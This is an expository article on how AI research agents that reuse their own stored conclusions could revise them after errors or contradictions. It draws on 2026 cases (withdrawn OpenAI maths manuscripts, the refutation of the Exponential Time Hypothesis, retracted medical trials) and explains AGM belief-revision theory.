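# How AI Reasoners That Build on Their Own Conclusions Should Revise Them After Contradictions

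## Why one wrong conclusion can spread through later work

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. Suppose someone believes that the library opens every weekday and that today is a weekday, and so concludes that the library is open. They then find the door locked. They have to give up the conclusion and at least one of the two beliefs behind it, because those beliefs together imply the conclusion. Logic alone does not determine which to give up. Philosophers have studied what a rational person would do, and computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases and reasoning programs. The problem now also arises for AI systems that carry out research, because they store their conclusions and start later work from them.

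### Automated researchers and the results they reuse

In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define an autonomous research agent as a system, driven by a large language model, that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The definition covers a program that only proposes hypotheses as well as one that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript. People remain involved to varying degrees. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

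*AutoSci* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system, built at Peking University, that builds on its own results. The system's memory has two regions. One is a workspace for the current project, with a page for each idea, experiment, manuscript and review. The other holds long-term knowledge in pages on topics, papers, concepts and methods, connected by typed links. When a project ends, the system writes its validated ideas, experimental findings and failed attempts into the long-term region, and the next project draws its ideas from there. A result from one project can therefore become background for another, alongside what the system has read in published papers.

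Qian and colleagues put every new memory entry through a check they call Trust Guard because, they write, "memory errors can propagate to future projects". A fixed program checks the form of the entry, and a separate reviewing agent checks whether evidence supports it and whether it agrees with the existing memory. Entries that fail go into quarantine. This should stop some errors, though a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the entry. The check is also limited to the evidence available at the time. If an entry passes in March and turns out to be wrong in June, three months of other work may depend on it.

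Results also feed into later work by shorter and longer routes than AutoSci's. The AI Scientist (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026) takes notes after each experiment, like a laboratory journal, then plans further experiments and writes its paper from those notes. PaperClaw (*PaperClaw*, 2026) assembles papers from its own earlier hypothesis reports. Finished papers can also support further papers. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a sign error in one manuscript that also broke the construction two others used.

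A wrong conclusion can spread furthest through training data. If developers train a new model on text that an older model wrote, the older model's mistakes can end up in the new model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can't be deleted like entries in a list. Not every system has this problem. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical research agent of the same name that produced 120 record-setting results in a few days while its model weights stayed fixed. The agent carried its experience forward in handover notes, a list of dead ends and stored lessons. Its numerical results are comparatively safe to build on because a fixed verifier checks them. But the lessons and dead ends are the agent's own interpretation of what happened, and a wrong entry could keep it from trying a good method for a long time.

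Ding and colleagues write, "A reused memory is itself a discovery claim." An agent that acts on a stored statement relies on the statement still being true and on someone having derived it properly.

### Premises, conclusions and the links between them

A reasoner's *store* is the collection of premises and earlier conclusions that it draws on in later work. A *premise* is a stored statement that the reasoner accepts without having derived it from other stored statements. A *derived conclusion* is a statement that the reasoner accepts because it inferred it from others in the store. A *justification* is a record of such an inference, listing the conclusion and the statements it came from. A *descendant* of a statement is any conclusion that rests on it, directly or through other conclusions. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo et al., 2026) describes the memories of AI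 agents in the same way, with an arrow from each source fact or derived memory to whatever the agent concluded from it. The descendants of a fact are the memories that one can reach by following the arrows from it.

The running example is a hypothetical automated researcher studying a training method, M. It compares M with a baseline on benchmark D, a fixed set of test questions, and stores six statements.

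| Label | Statement | Grounds in the store |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Benchmark D contains no training data | none (premise) |
| p2 | The scoring script is right | none (premise) |
| p3 | A separate replication favoured method M | none (premise) |
| c1 | M beats the baseline | p1 and p2 together; also p3 alone |
| c2 | M's gain grows with model size | c1 and p1 |
| c3 | The gain will be larger at the next size | c2 |

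The first premise, p1, matters because a model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers. It is also a premise for c2, because larger models tend to memorise more, so leaked questions could distort the comparison more as the models grow. Conclusion c1 has two justifications, either of which would be enough on its own. All three conclusions are descendants of p1.

"Premise" describes a statement's place in the store, not how certain it is. The experiment that established p3 lies outside the store, so the researcher holds p3 as a bare statement. A derived conclusion can end up in the same position if the system discards its grounds to save space. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Reclaim Evaluation*. In one test problem, a model had wrongly concluded that a purchase came to $55. A shortened memory kept the total but dropped the list of items and prices, and a later message identified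 where the mistake was without giving the right answer. Without the list, the model could not recompute the total. Four of the eight models tended to repeat the wrong value with confidence, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models declined to answer. When a memory of the same size kept the list instead of the total, the correction usually worked.

### False premises, unsupported premises and contradictions

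Three different events can upset a store like this one, and they call for different responses.

A premise may turn out to be false. Suppose the researcher finds a bug in the scoring script. It now has positive reason to accept the negation of p2. Doing so requires *revision*, which means accepting a new statement and giving up enough old ones to stay consistent.

A premise may lose its support without being shown false. Suppose the laboratory behind the replication withdraws its report because it can no longer find the raw data. The researcher then has no reason to accept p3, but also no reason to accept its negation, since nobody has shown that the replication went against M. The fitting response is *contraction*, which means ceasing to accept a statement without accepting its negation. Contraction leaves the reasoner with no opinion on the matter, unlike revision, which gives it a new one.

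Two conclusions may also contradict each other. For example, the reasoner may conclude in one project that M helps at every model size, and in another, using different entries, that M harms small models. These cannot both be true, so at least one rests on a false statement or a bad inference. The contradiction does not show where the error is, so the reasoner has to choose what to doubt before it can contract or revise anything. It faces much the same choice when an observation contradicts a stored conclusion.

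A system that treats lost support as refutation would conclude from "the replication's data are missing" that "the replication went against M", which nobody has found. It could make a similar mistake with conclusions that depend on a premise. If the premise proves false, they lose one of their supports, but that alone does not make them false. In the simplest case, given by Chae and colleagues, an agent answered yes to a question because at least one of A and B had to be true, and both seemed to be. If A later proves false and B still holds, the answer remains yes.

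Both operations require more than deleting c1 from the store. If the researcher changes nothing else, p1 and p2 still imply c1, as does p3, and the researcher will derive it again the next time they reason from those premises.

### How far one error reaches

Errors become likely when a conclusion needs many premises to be right. If it needs 100 independent premises, and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 90% if each premise is 99.9% likely to be right, and falls below 1% if each is 95% likely. The conclusion might still be true when a premise is wrong, either by luck or on other grounds.

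Real research often violates the assumption that premises are independent. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that produced three psychology studies. The first collected data online from 288 people, and the other two analysed the same data with different hypotheses. A fault in the data collection would damage all three. When premises tend to fail together, the chance that all of them are right is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. If 100 premises are each 99% likely to be right and always fail together, that chance is 99%. But when one premise fails, many others tend to fail with it.

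If every conclusion feeds two new ones in the next round of work, one wrong conclusion has 2 descendants after the first round, 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 after five, and 2,046 after ten. The damage therefore depends in large part on how long the error lasts. Chae and colleagues saw this on a small scale in their simulations, where the longer an error went uncorrected, the more conclusions the agent had formed on top of it.

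Counting every conclusion downstream of an error overstates the damage, though, because many of them may be true anyway. In the same simulations, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair, but the reasoner does not know in advance which ones.

Errors also don't reliably disappear with use. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in a conversational agent's memory across 20 scenes and tracked them. By the end of the dialogue, 80% were still there, and the agent cited the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. When asked to diagnose the fault without any feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. The experiment tested one model on a small set of scenes, so the exact figures may not apply to research agents. The mechanism probably does, because a stored error looks like any other piece of evidence.

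An agent may write the same error down twice. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error's effect on later behaviour from its *reproduction*. In reproduction, a faulty rule shapes the agent's next runs, and the agent then distils those runs into a new rule with the same fault. If the store doesn't record the justification for each rule, the newer one looks like independent confirmation of the older.

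### Why a contradiction is worse than an ordinary mistake

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction implies every statement, while an ordinary false statement implies only some. If the store contains both a statement p and its negation, any statement q can be derived from them in four lines.

1. p (in the store)
2. p or q (from line 1, since "p or q" is true whenever p is)
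3. not-p (also in the store)
4. q (from lines 2 and 3, since one of the two must hold and p does not)

Logicians call this *explosion*. Each step looks harmless, and people use both kinds of inference every day. But q could be "M halves the cost of training", and repeating the same four lines with the negation of q would prove that M does not. After one contradiction, a reasoner that accepted everything its store implied would accept every statement and its negation, so it could no longer use its conclusions to tell true statements from false ones.

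Ding and colleagues point out that when a fact changes, a search of an agent's memory returns the old value and the new one with almost the same score, because the score measures how well an entry fits the query, not whether it is true. The wording of the question may then determine which value the agent builds on. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, but no language model works through its memory this way, and an agent with two conflicting entries does not begin to assert arbitrary sentences. This principle, called explosion, matters here mainly as a limit on theory, because classical logic gives a reasoner with an inconsistent store no way to identify which of its conclusions are still worth using.

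### The puzzle

The automated researcher now trains a model at the next size and makes an observation, o: the gain is no larger than before.

If o is right, c3 is false. Removing c3 is not enough, because it follows from c2, which is still in the store. So the researcher must also remove c2 and, for the same reason, at least one of c2's own grounds, c1 and p1. It could doubt p1 and suppose that test questions leaked into the training data, but p1 also supports c1. It could doubt c1, but c1 has two separate justifications, and only one of them involves the scoring script, a likely source of error. Or o itself might be wrong, since a training run at a new size can go wrong for reasons unrelated to M.

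The example assumes that every inference in the table is sound. Inferences in real research are often less certain. The step from c2 to c3, for instance, extrapolates a trend, and a scientist might well keep the trend and reject the extrapolation. Even if we rule out that option, nothing in the store ranks the others or determines whether to keep "M beats the baseline".

The researcher must first decide what to give up. The AGM theory of belief change, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, sets conditions that a rational choice should meet. The researcher must also find everything in the store that depended on what it gave up. Truth maintenance systems, programs that keep a justification for each conclusion, do this by following the recorded links. Both steps take time, and the other projects that use the store may not be able to wait, so the researcher also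 needs a way to reason while o and c3 are both still in place. Paraconsistent logics address this by rejecting the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

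## Cases in which published results lost their support

The hypothetical researcher with the failed prediction had stored only six statements and recorded all the connections between them. Published research contains far more statements, and researchers record the connections less carefully. In October 2026 mathematicians and computer scientists twice had to work out which results still had support, once after an error in a new manuscript and once after the refutation of a widely used assumption. Medicine has a longer record of the same problem, because medical researchers combine many trials into one estimate and journals sometimes retract one of those trials afterwards.

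### OpenAI's withdrawn mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 families of results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have problems and promised to fix them quickly.

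OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to its announcement, which Retraction Watch reported, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, belongs to algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. An abelian eightfold is an eight-dimensional shape of this kind whose points can be added together, and a Weil class is a piece of information about its overall structure. Proving that such a class is algebraic means showing that it comes from smaller shapes inside the large one, also defined by polynomial equations.

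A construction in mathematics is a recipe for an object with some stated property. Once one paper has given the recipe and proved that it works, later papers can use the object without repeating the proof. Many constructions depend on terms cancelling, so a wrong sign can ruin them. For example, a recipe might be meant to produce the terms *a* and −*a*, and a later proof might need their sum to be zero. If the second term is really +*a*, the sum is 2*a*, and the object lacks the needed property unless *a* is zero. The later paper would then fail to prove its theorem even if every step it added were valid.

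The two dependent manuscripts were therefore descendants of the faulty one. OpenAI could have kept them if it had found another way to build the object, much as the hypothetical researcher could keep "M beats the baseline" because of the replication alone. OpenAI's stated policy is roughly the same. According to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it cannot repair it.

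The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, so withdrawals and revisions together affected 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. 金融界 lists repairs to proofs, corrections to statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a correction to one outdated citation. A repaired proof gives the same conclusion a new justification, so nothing in the store that depends on it has to change. A corrected statement is more serious, because later work may have used the part that was wrong. Clearer dependencies don't change the results but make later errors easier to trace.

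The withdrawals call for contraction rather than revision. OpenAI announced that an argument and a construction had failed, and each withdrawn paper includes an explanation of the gap in its proof. A gap leaves a theorem unproved, whereas a counterexample would show it to be false. A reader who had accepted the three theorems because of these manuscripts should therefore stop believing them without concluding that they are false. Someone may still prove all three another way.

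A complete Lean version of the faulty argument should have failed at the wrong sign, so presumably none existed, at least for the part containing the error. The manuscript on Weil classes is dated 18 September, 19 days before its withdrawal, and was public for only the last of those days. Wider reading may have helped expose the error, but the dates alone can't establish that.

This is close to the easiest possible case, because one organisation had produced all three manuscripts and kept them in the same repository, and mathematical papers usually identify the earlier results they use. Constantin notes that OpenAI also keeps every earlier version public. This helps readers who relied on an old version find out what changed, but it also leaves faulty text available to any program that collects papers and ignores the notices attached to them.

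### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later the same month, computer scientists lost an assumption they had built on for more than 25 years. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables or their negations and is met if at least one of the three holds. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices of values, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

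Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2^(*cn*). Better algorithms could lower *c*, but never to zero. The strong version, SETH, concerns *k*-SAT, where each condition has *k* variables. Under SETH, for every ε greater than zero there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)*n*). The saving over trying every choice would therefore shrink towards nothing as the conditions get longer.

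Both are false. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explained the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with William Gasarch. OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm that solves *k*-SAT, for any fixed *k*, in a time that depends mainly on the factor

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The O hides a constant multiplier. Apart from that constant, dividing the exponent by *n* gives log log *n* / √log *n*, which tends to zero as *n* grows. Under ETH, this ratio would have to stay above some fixed positive *c*. The ratio falls slowly, though. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 65,536 variables, 3/4 for 2⁶⁴, and 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶. The algorithm refutes the hypothesis but may not be useful on any formula a person would want to solve.

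The refutation of ETH came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute it. Anthropic then released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler follow-up proofs. The negation of ETH therefore has more than one justification, although the follow-ups are not independent discoveries.

The hypothesis mattered because researchers had used it to show that many other problems were hard. Computational Complexity gives three examples:

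- If ETH is true, then Clique, the problem of finding a large group of mutually connected points in a network, takes time 2^(Ω(*n*)) on a network of *n* points. That means at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero.
- If ETH is true, then no algorithm finds a clique of a given size *k* in time *f*(*k*)·*n*^(o(*k*)), whatever the function *f*. Checking every group of *k* points, which takes time *n*^(O(*k*)), is then essentially the best method.
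- If SETH is true, then no algorithm solves the orthogonal vectors problem in time *n*^(2−ε), for any ε above zero, when the vectors' length grows faster than log *n*. The input here is *n* lists of zeros and ones, and the task is to find two lists that never have a one in the same position. Comparing every pair takes time of about *n*².

All three theorems are as true now as they were before October. A proof that ETH implies a bound on Clique does not assume that ETH is true, so it is still valid. The theorem is less useful now because nobody can combine it with ETH to conclude that Clique is hard. Fortnow makes the same distinction when he writes that the failure of ETH and SETH does not mean that their implications are false.

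How the refutation of ETH affects a related statement depends on the direction of the implication. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false. ETH implies the bound for cliques of size *k*, but that bound could still be true even though ETH is false.

| Statement | Relation to the hypotheses | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| SETH | Implies ETH | False |
| "If ETH is true, cliques of size *k* are hard to find" | A theorem with ETH as its condition | Still true |
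| "Cliques of size *k* are hard to find" | Derived from that theorem and ETH | Loses this support |
| "Orthogonal vectors takes about *n*² time" | Derived from SETH | Loses this support |

The first example on Fortnow's list, the claim that Clique in general takes time 2^(Ω(*n*)), is worse off than the other two because the new algorithm can be used to disprove it. Clique can be written as a formula with a variable for each of the network's *n* points, which is true when the point belongs to the chosen group. For every pair of unconnected points, a condition allows at most one of them in the group. Further conditions count the chosen points and require the total to reach the desired size. A standard counting circuit needs only a number of extra variables proportional to *n*, so the total number of variables is also proportional to *n*. The new algorithm therefore solves the formula faster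 than 2^(*cn*) for every *c* above zero, once *n* is large enough.

A reasoner that had stored all three hardness results would need to revise one and contract the other two. It could tell from the words "if ETH is true" or "if SETH is true" which conclusions need attention, but somebody would then have to do the mathematics to find out what should happen to each.

According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm does not help with two other famous problems, Traveling Salesman and Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT requires too many variables. The fastest known methods take time of about 2ⁿ for the first and 2^(*n*/2) for the second. Suppose a translation turned a problem with *n* items into a formula with *n*² variables. Apart from the slowly falling ratio, the exponent in the running time would then be close to *n*², much larger than the old method's *n*. The refutation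 therefore does not mean that hard problems in general have become easy.

Accepting that ETH is false also supports new conclusions. O'Donnell's paper includes Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that an ordinary machine can simulate *T* steps of a nondeterministic machine (an idealised computer that can guess) in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than *T*. This result depends on the new algorithm and not just on the absence of ETH, so contraction could not have produced it.

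#### How the stated assumption helped

Computer scientists could quickly identify the results that relied on ETH by searching for papers whose theorems state it as a condition. Fortnow also points to a new book on such results by Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, which he calls "badly timed". A reader of the book can separate what its authors proved from what they assumed. Similarly, truth maintenance systems label a program's conclusions to show which assumptions they depend on.

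The habit arose because researchers lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds unconditionally and so relied on assumptions, as Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He wrote that nobody could be completely confident of the stronger assumptions, including SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. That forecast was reasonable, and SETH did survive for another ten years. A reasonable premise can still be false, which is a good reason to keep stating results as conditional on it.

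People can easily drop the condition when they repeat a result. Fortnow was replying to Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, who had complained about press reports that oversold theoretical results. One of Vardi's examples was edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. Researchers had shown that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute edit distance in substantially less than quadratic time. Some reports presented this as a proof that nobody could improve on the known algorithm. An automated researcher that stored a sentence from such a report would have recorded the bound as a premise without its condition, so a search of its store for "SETH" in November 2026 would not have found it.

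Some groups of problems are linked in both directions. Gasarch discusses one in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, which he wrote about two years before publishing it in November 2026 because it was dated. The 3SUM problem asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. Gasarch counts about 15 to 20 problems that are equivalent to it, in the sense that a substantially faster than quadratic algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all the others. When he wrote the text, most researchers believed that no such algorithm existed, partly because many people had looked for one and failed. Finding one would make the hardness claim false for every problem in the group, whereas refuting ETH would only remove support for the hardness claim about cliques of size *k*, because that link runs one way.

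Proving a hypothesis has the opposite effect from refuting it. Mathematicians had derived many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Its proof in November 2026, which Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), made those theorems unconditional.

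### Retracted trials in medical reviews

Mathematical results usually depend on all of their premises, so one broken step can leave a theorem unproved, whereas medical evidence tends to accumulate across studies. A systematic review gathers the trials of a treatment, and a meta-analysis pools their results into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise trials. If a journal retracts one of the trials, the others still provide some evidence, and the pooled estimate may or may not hold.

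In an invented example, the estimated effect is 0.10 in each of two trials, with a standard error of 0.10, and 0.60 in a third, with a standard error of 0.15. (The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance.) A common method weights each trial by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives weights of 100, 100 and about 44. The pooled effect is (10 + 10 + 26.7) / 244.4, or about 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.32. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. Without the third trial, the estimate drops to 0.10 and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so the treatment still appears to help but the result is no longer significant.

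Chang Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens in VITALITY Study I, published in the *BMJ* in 2025. They took 1,330 randomised trials in humans, retracted for any reason, from a public database of retractions. They then followed citations of these trials to find systematic reviews that had pooled their data, excluding reviews that only mentioned them. They found 847 such reviews, containing 3,902 meta-analyses that they could reproduce, and recalculated each meta-analysis without the retracted trials.

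| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The pooled effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The first two rows both include the cases in the third. Most pooled results kept both their direction and their significance. Similarly, most of the dependent conclusions in Chae and colleagues' simulations needed no repair. The two studies measure different things and do not confirm each other, but in both settings a reasoner that deleted every conclusion that depended on a bad premise would have lost many it could have kept.

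Pooled results based on fewer studies were more likely to change, as one would expect, because a single trial carries more weight among four than among forty. An automated researcher with limited time could therefore start by rechecking the conclusions that have the fewest other supports.

The team also checked clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment, and found that 157 guideline documents had used evidence from 68 of the reviews with distorted results. Retracting a trial does not by itself correct a review that included it or a guideline based on that review. Somebody has to follow the citations and repeat the calculation, as this team did years after many of the original publications.

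Removing a retracted trial from a meta-analysis is contraction, since the researchers treat its data as missing. This is the right choice because a journal may retract a trial for fabricated data, an honest mistake, or lack of ethical approval, and a trial that lacked approval could still have accurate data.

The 16% should be read with some caution because statistical significance depends on a threshold, so a tiny change can move a result from one side to the other. Removing any trial, even a sound one, also leaves less data and widens the confidence interval. Some results may have lost significance for that reason rather than because the retracted trial was misleading. This is less of a problem for changes of direction, though an estimate very close to zero can easily change direction too. The percentages are best read as the share of conclusions that needed rechecking after a retraction,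 not the share that were wrong.

### Errors and dependents missing from the records

Each of these cases began when somebody found an error. Errors that nobody finds don't appear in retraction databases, so the number of known errors is a poor guide to the total. Three withdrawals correspond to about six fatal errors if checking finds half of them, and to about thirty if it finds a tenth. The 722 manuscripts had been public for one day when OpenAI withdrew three of them, so the 0.4% withdrawal rate covers only the errors found by then and is not an estimate of how many of the proofs are wrong.

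The errors that people find are also unlikely to be typical. Readers probably check a surprising or much-used result more carefully than an obscure one. ETH received an unusual amount of attention for decades, while a minor assumption in a single laboratory's notes might never attract any. The figures from VITALITY Study I likewise apply only to trials that journals had already retracted. Faulty trials that have not been retracted might distort pooled results more or less often, and nobody can remove them from a calculation until they are identified.

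In all three cases, the count of affected conclusions is also only a minimum, and nobody knows how many were missed. OpenAI identified two dependent manuscripts in its own collection, but that count would not include private work by a person or an AI agent who read the faulty construction on 6 October and used it. A search for theorems that state ETH as a condition misses any text that says only that a problem "is hard". Xu and colleagues could trace a trial only to reviews that the databases listed as citing it and that gave enough detail for the team to repeat the calculation. They could not trace a prescription that a doctor changed after reading one of the retracted trials, because the change left no citation.

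## The AGM theory of rational belief change

For the withdrawn proofs, the refuted hypothesis and the retracted trials, somebody had already found the faulty statement, and the remaining work was to trace what depended on it. The hypothetical researcher has a harder problem because it does not yet know which premise to blame. Its observation o, that method M's gain is no larger at the next model size, contradicts its stored prediction c3. The AGM theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally which premise to give up.

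Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) presented the theory in *On the logic of theory change*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had previously worked together on changes in legal codes. Repealing a rule raises much the same problem as giving up a belief, because the repeal achieves little if the remaining rules still imply the repealed one.

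### Belief sets and the three operations

The theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains everything that follows from it. If Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A, then K is a belief set when K = Cn(K). Such a set is infinite, because a reasoner that believes p3 also believes "p3 or it is raining", "p3 or it is snowing", and so on. Nobody holds that many beliefs in mind, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what a reasoner is committed to believing. On this reading, the researcher was committed to c3 as soon as it accepted the premises and inferences that led to c3, even before writing c3 down.

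Contracting K by p gives K ÷ p, in which the remaining beliefs no longer imply p, and revising K by p gives K ∗ p. A third operation, *expansion*, adds p without removing anything and is defined as K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).

Expansion is safe only if the new statement is compatible with the old beliefs. The researcher's K contains c3, and o is the negation of c3, so K + o would contain every statement whatever, by explosion. The researcher needs revision instead, which the *Levi identity* builds out of the other two operations:

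K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The reasoner first gives up the negation of p and then adds p, which no longer contradicts its other beliefs. Here the negation of o is c3, so the researcher contracts by c3 and then adds o. Adding o is trivial, so all the difficulty is in the contraction.

### The revision postulates

The theory sets eight conditions on revision, known as postulates. The first six are basic and the last two are supplementary.

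| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner accepts the new statement |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The reasoner gains no beliefs except p and what follows from p and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p is compatible with the old beliefs, the reasoner keeps them all |
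| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only a self-contradictory input can make the beliefs inconsistent |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together gives no beliefs beyond those from revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the beliefs after revising by p, learning both together gives all the beliefs that revising by p and then adding q gives |

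Suppose the researcher learns o and also that the training run took nine hours. If its beliefs after accepting o don't conflict with the second fact, the supplementary postulates together imply that it should end up with the same beliefs whether it learns the two facts in one report or in two.

The postulates describe how a rational reasoner would revise, so an ordinary person who breaks them does not refute them. Camargo (2026) argues in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that such cases only show that people sometimes revise irrationally. Researchers can also use the postulates as a test, as AGM-Bench does for language models. But Camargo's defence works only if rationality requires each postulate, and critics have doubted this of Success in particular.

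### Partial meet contraction

A good contraction removes c3 without giving up more than it has to. Alchourrón and colleagues construct one in three steps:

1. Find every subset of K that does not imply p but would imply it if one added any other member of K. These subsets are the *remainders*, and K⊥p is the set of them all.
2. Choose the best remainders. A *selection function*, γ, makes this choice and must pick at least one if there are any.
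3. Keep the statements that all the chosen remainders have in common, so that K ÷ p = ⋂γ(K⊥p).

"Meet" is a mathematical word for intersection, and the construction is "partial" because it may intersect only some of the remainders.

The same steps work on a *belief base*, a set of explicitly accepted statements that need not contain their consequences. The researcher's base has three members: p1 (benchmark D contains no training data), p2 (the scoring script is right) and p3 (a separate replication favoured M). Suppose the researcher treats its inferences as beyond doubt. It infers c1 (M beats the baseline) either from p1 and p2 together or from p3 alone. It then infers c2 (the gain grows with model size) from c1 and p1, and c3 from c2.

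The researcher therefore needs p1 and at least one of p2 and p3 to reach c3. Three of the base's eight subsets yield c3: {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} and the whole base. Of the other five, the empty set, {p2} and {p3} are not remainders, because each can be enlarged without yielding c3. That leaves two remainders, {p2, p3} and {p1}, and three possible selections: either one alone, or both.

| Selected remainders | Premises kept | Is c1 kept? | What follows once the researcher adds o |
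|---|---|---|---|
| {p2, p3} | p2 and p3 | Yes, because of p3 | p1 is false |
| {p1} | p1 | No | c1, p2 and p3 are all false |
| Both | None | No | p1 is not true together with p2, or together with p3 |

Selecting {p2, p3} loses the least, since the researcher gives up one premise and can still believe that M beats the baseline. Intersecting both remainders loses all three premises because they share no members, even though it looks cautious.

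The last column follows from treating the inferences as certain. If c3 is false, then so is c2, and c1 and p1 cannot both be true. A researcher that keeps c1 must therefore conclude that training data leaked into D, although nobody has looked for a leak. Selecting {p1} is even odder, because the researcher would have to deny that any replication favoured M, when a replication can favour a useless method by luck. It would be more realistic to put the inferences in the base too, so that the researcher could give them up. One remainder would then contain all three premises and lack only the extrapolation from c2 to c3.

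#### Why the selection should be neither too narrow nor too wide

Always selecting a single remainder loses the least, but on belief sets, revising this way leaves the researcher with an opinion on every claim. Suppose the researcher has no opinion on q, the claim that M helps with translation. Because K contains c3, it also contains "c3 or q" and "c3 or not-q". A remainder can't contain both, because together they imply c3, but it must contain one of them. If "c3 or q" is missing, adding it would bring c3 back, and in classical logic that can happen only if the remainder already implies "c3 or not-q". When the researcher then adds o, which rules out c3, it is left with either q or not-q. Observing a flat gain in one experiment has therefore given it an opinion about translation, and the same reasoning applies to every other claim.

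Selecting all the remainders, by contrast, gives up too many beliefs. With a belief set, the only old beliefs that survive are those that follow from o, so the researcher ends up believing only o and its consequences.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a reasoner can satisfy the AGM postulates even if it discards its entire belief set whenever an input contradicts any part of it. Later theorists therefore proposed further conditions, such as one that divides the belief set into parts that share no vocabulary and protects the parts unrelated to the input. A belief base already gives some of this protection. If the researcher's base also contained an unrelated premise about another method, that premise would be in every remainder and would therefore survive any selection.

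#### The representation theorem

Contraction has six basic postulates of its own. Closure, Vacuity and Extensionality closely resemble the revision postulates of the same names. Success requires that K ÷ p not contain p unless p is a logical truth, and Inclusion requires that K ÷ p ⊆ K, so that contraction adds nothing. *Recovery* is the remaining one:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

If the reasoner gives up p and then accepts it again, it should regain all its original beliefs. This requirement is meant to stop contraction from removing too much.

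Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies these six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Likewise, an operation satisfies the six basic revision postulates if and only if it can be built from a partial meet contraction by the Levi identity. Anyone who accepts the postulates is therefore committed to the three-step construction and has only the selection function left to choose. If this function always picks the best remainders according to one transitive ranking, the resulting revision also satisfies the two supplementary postulates.

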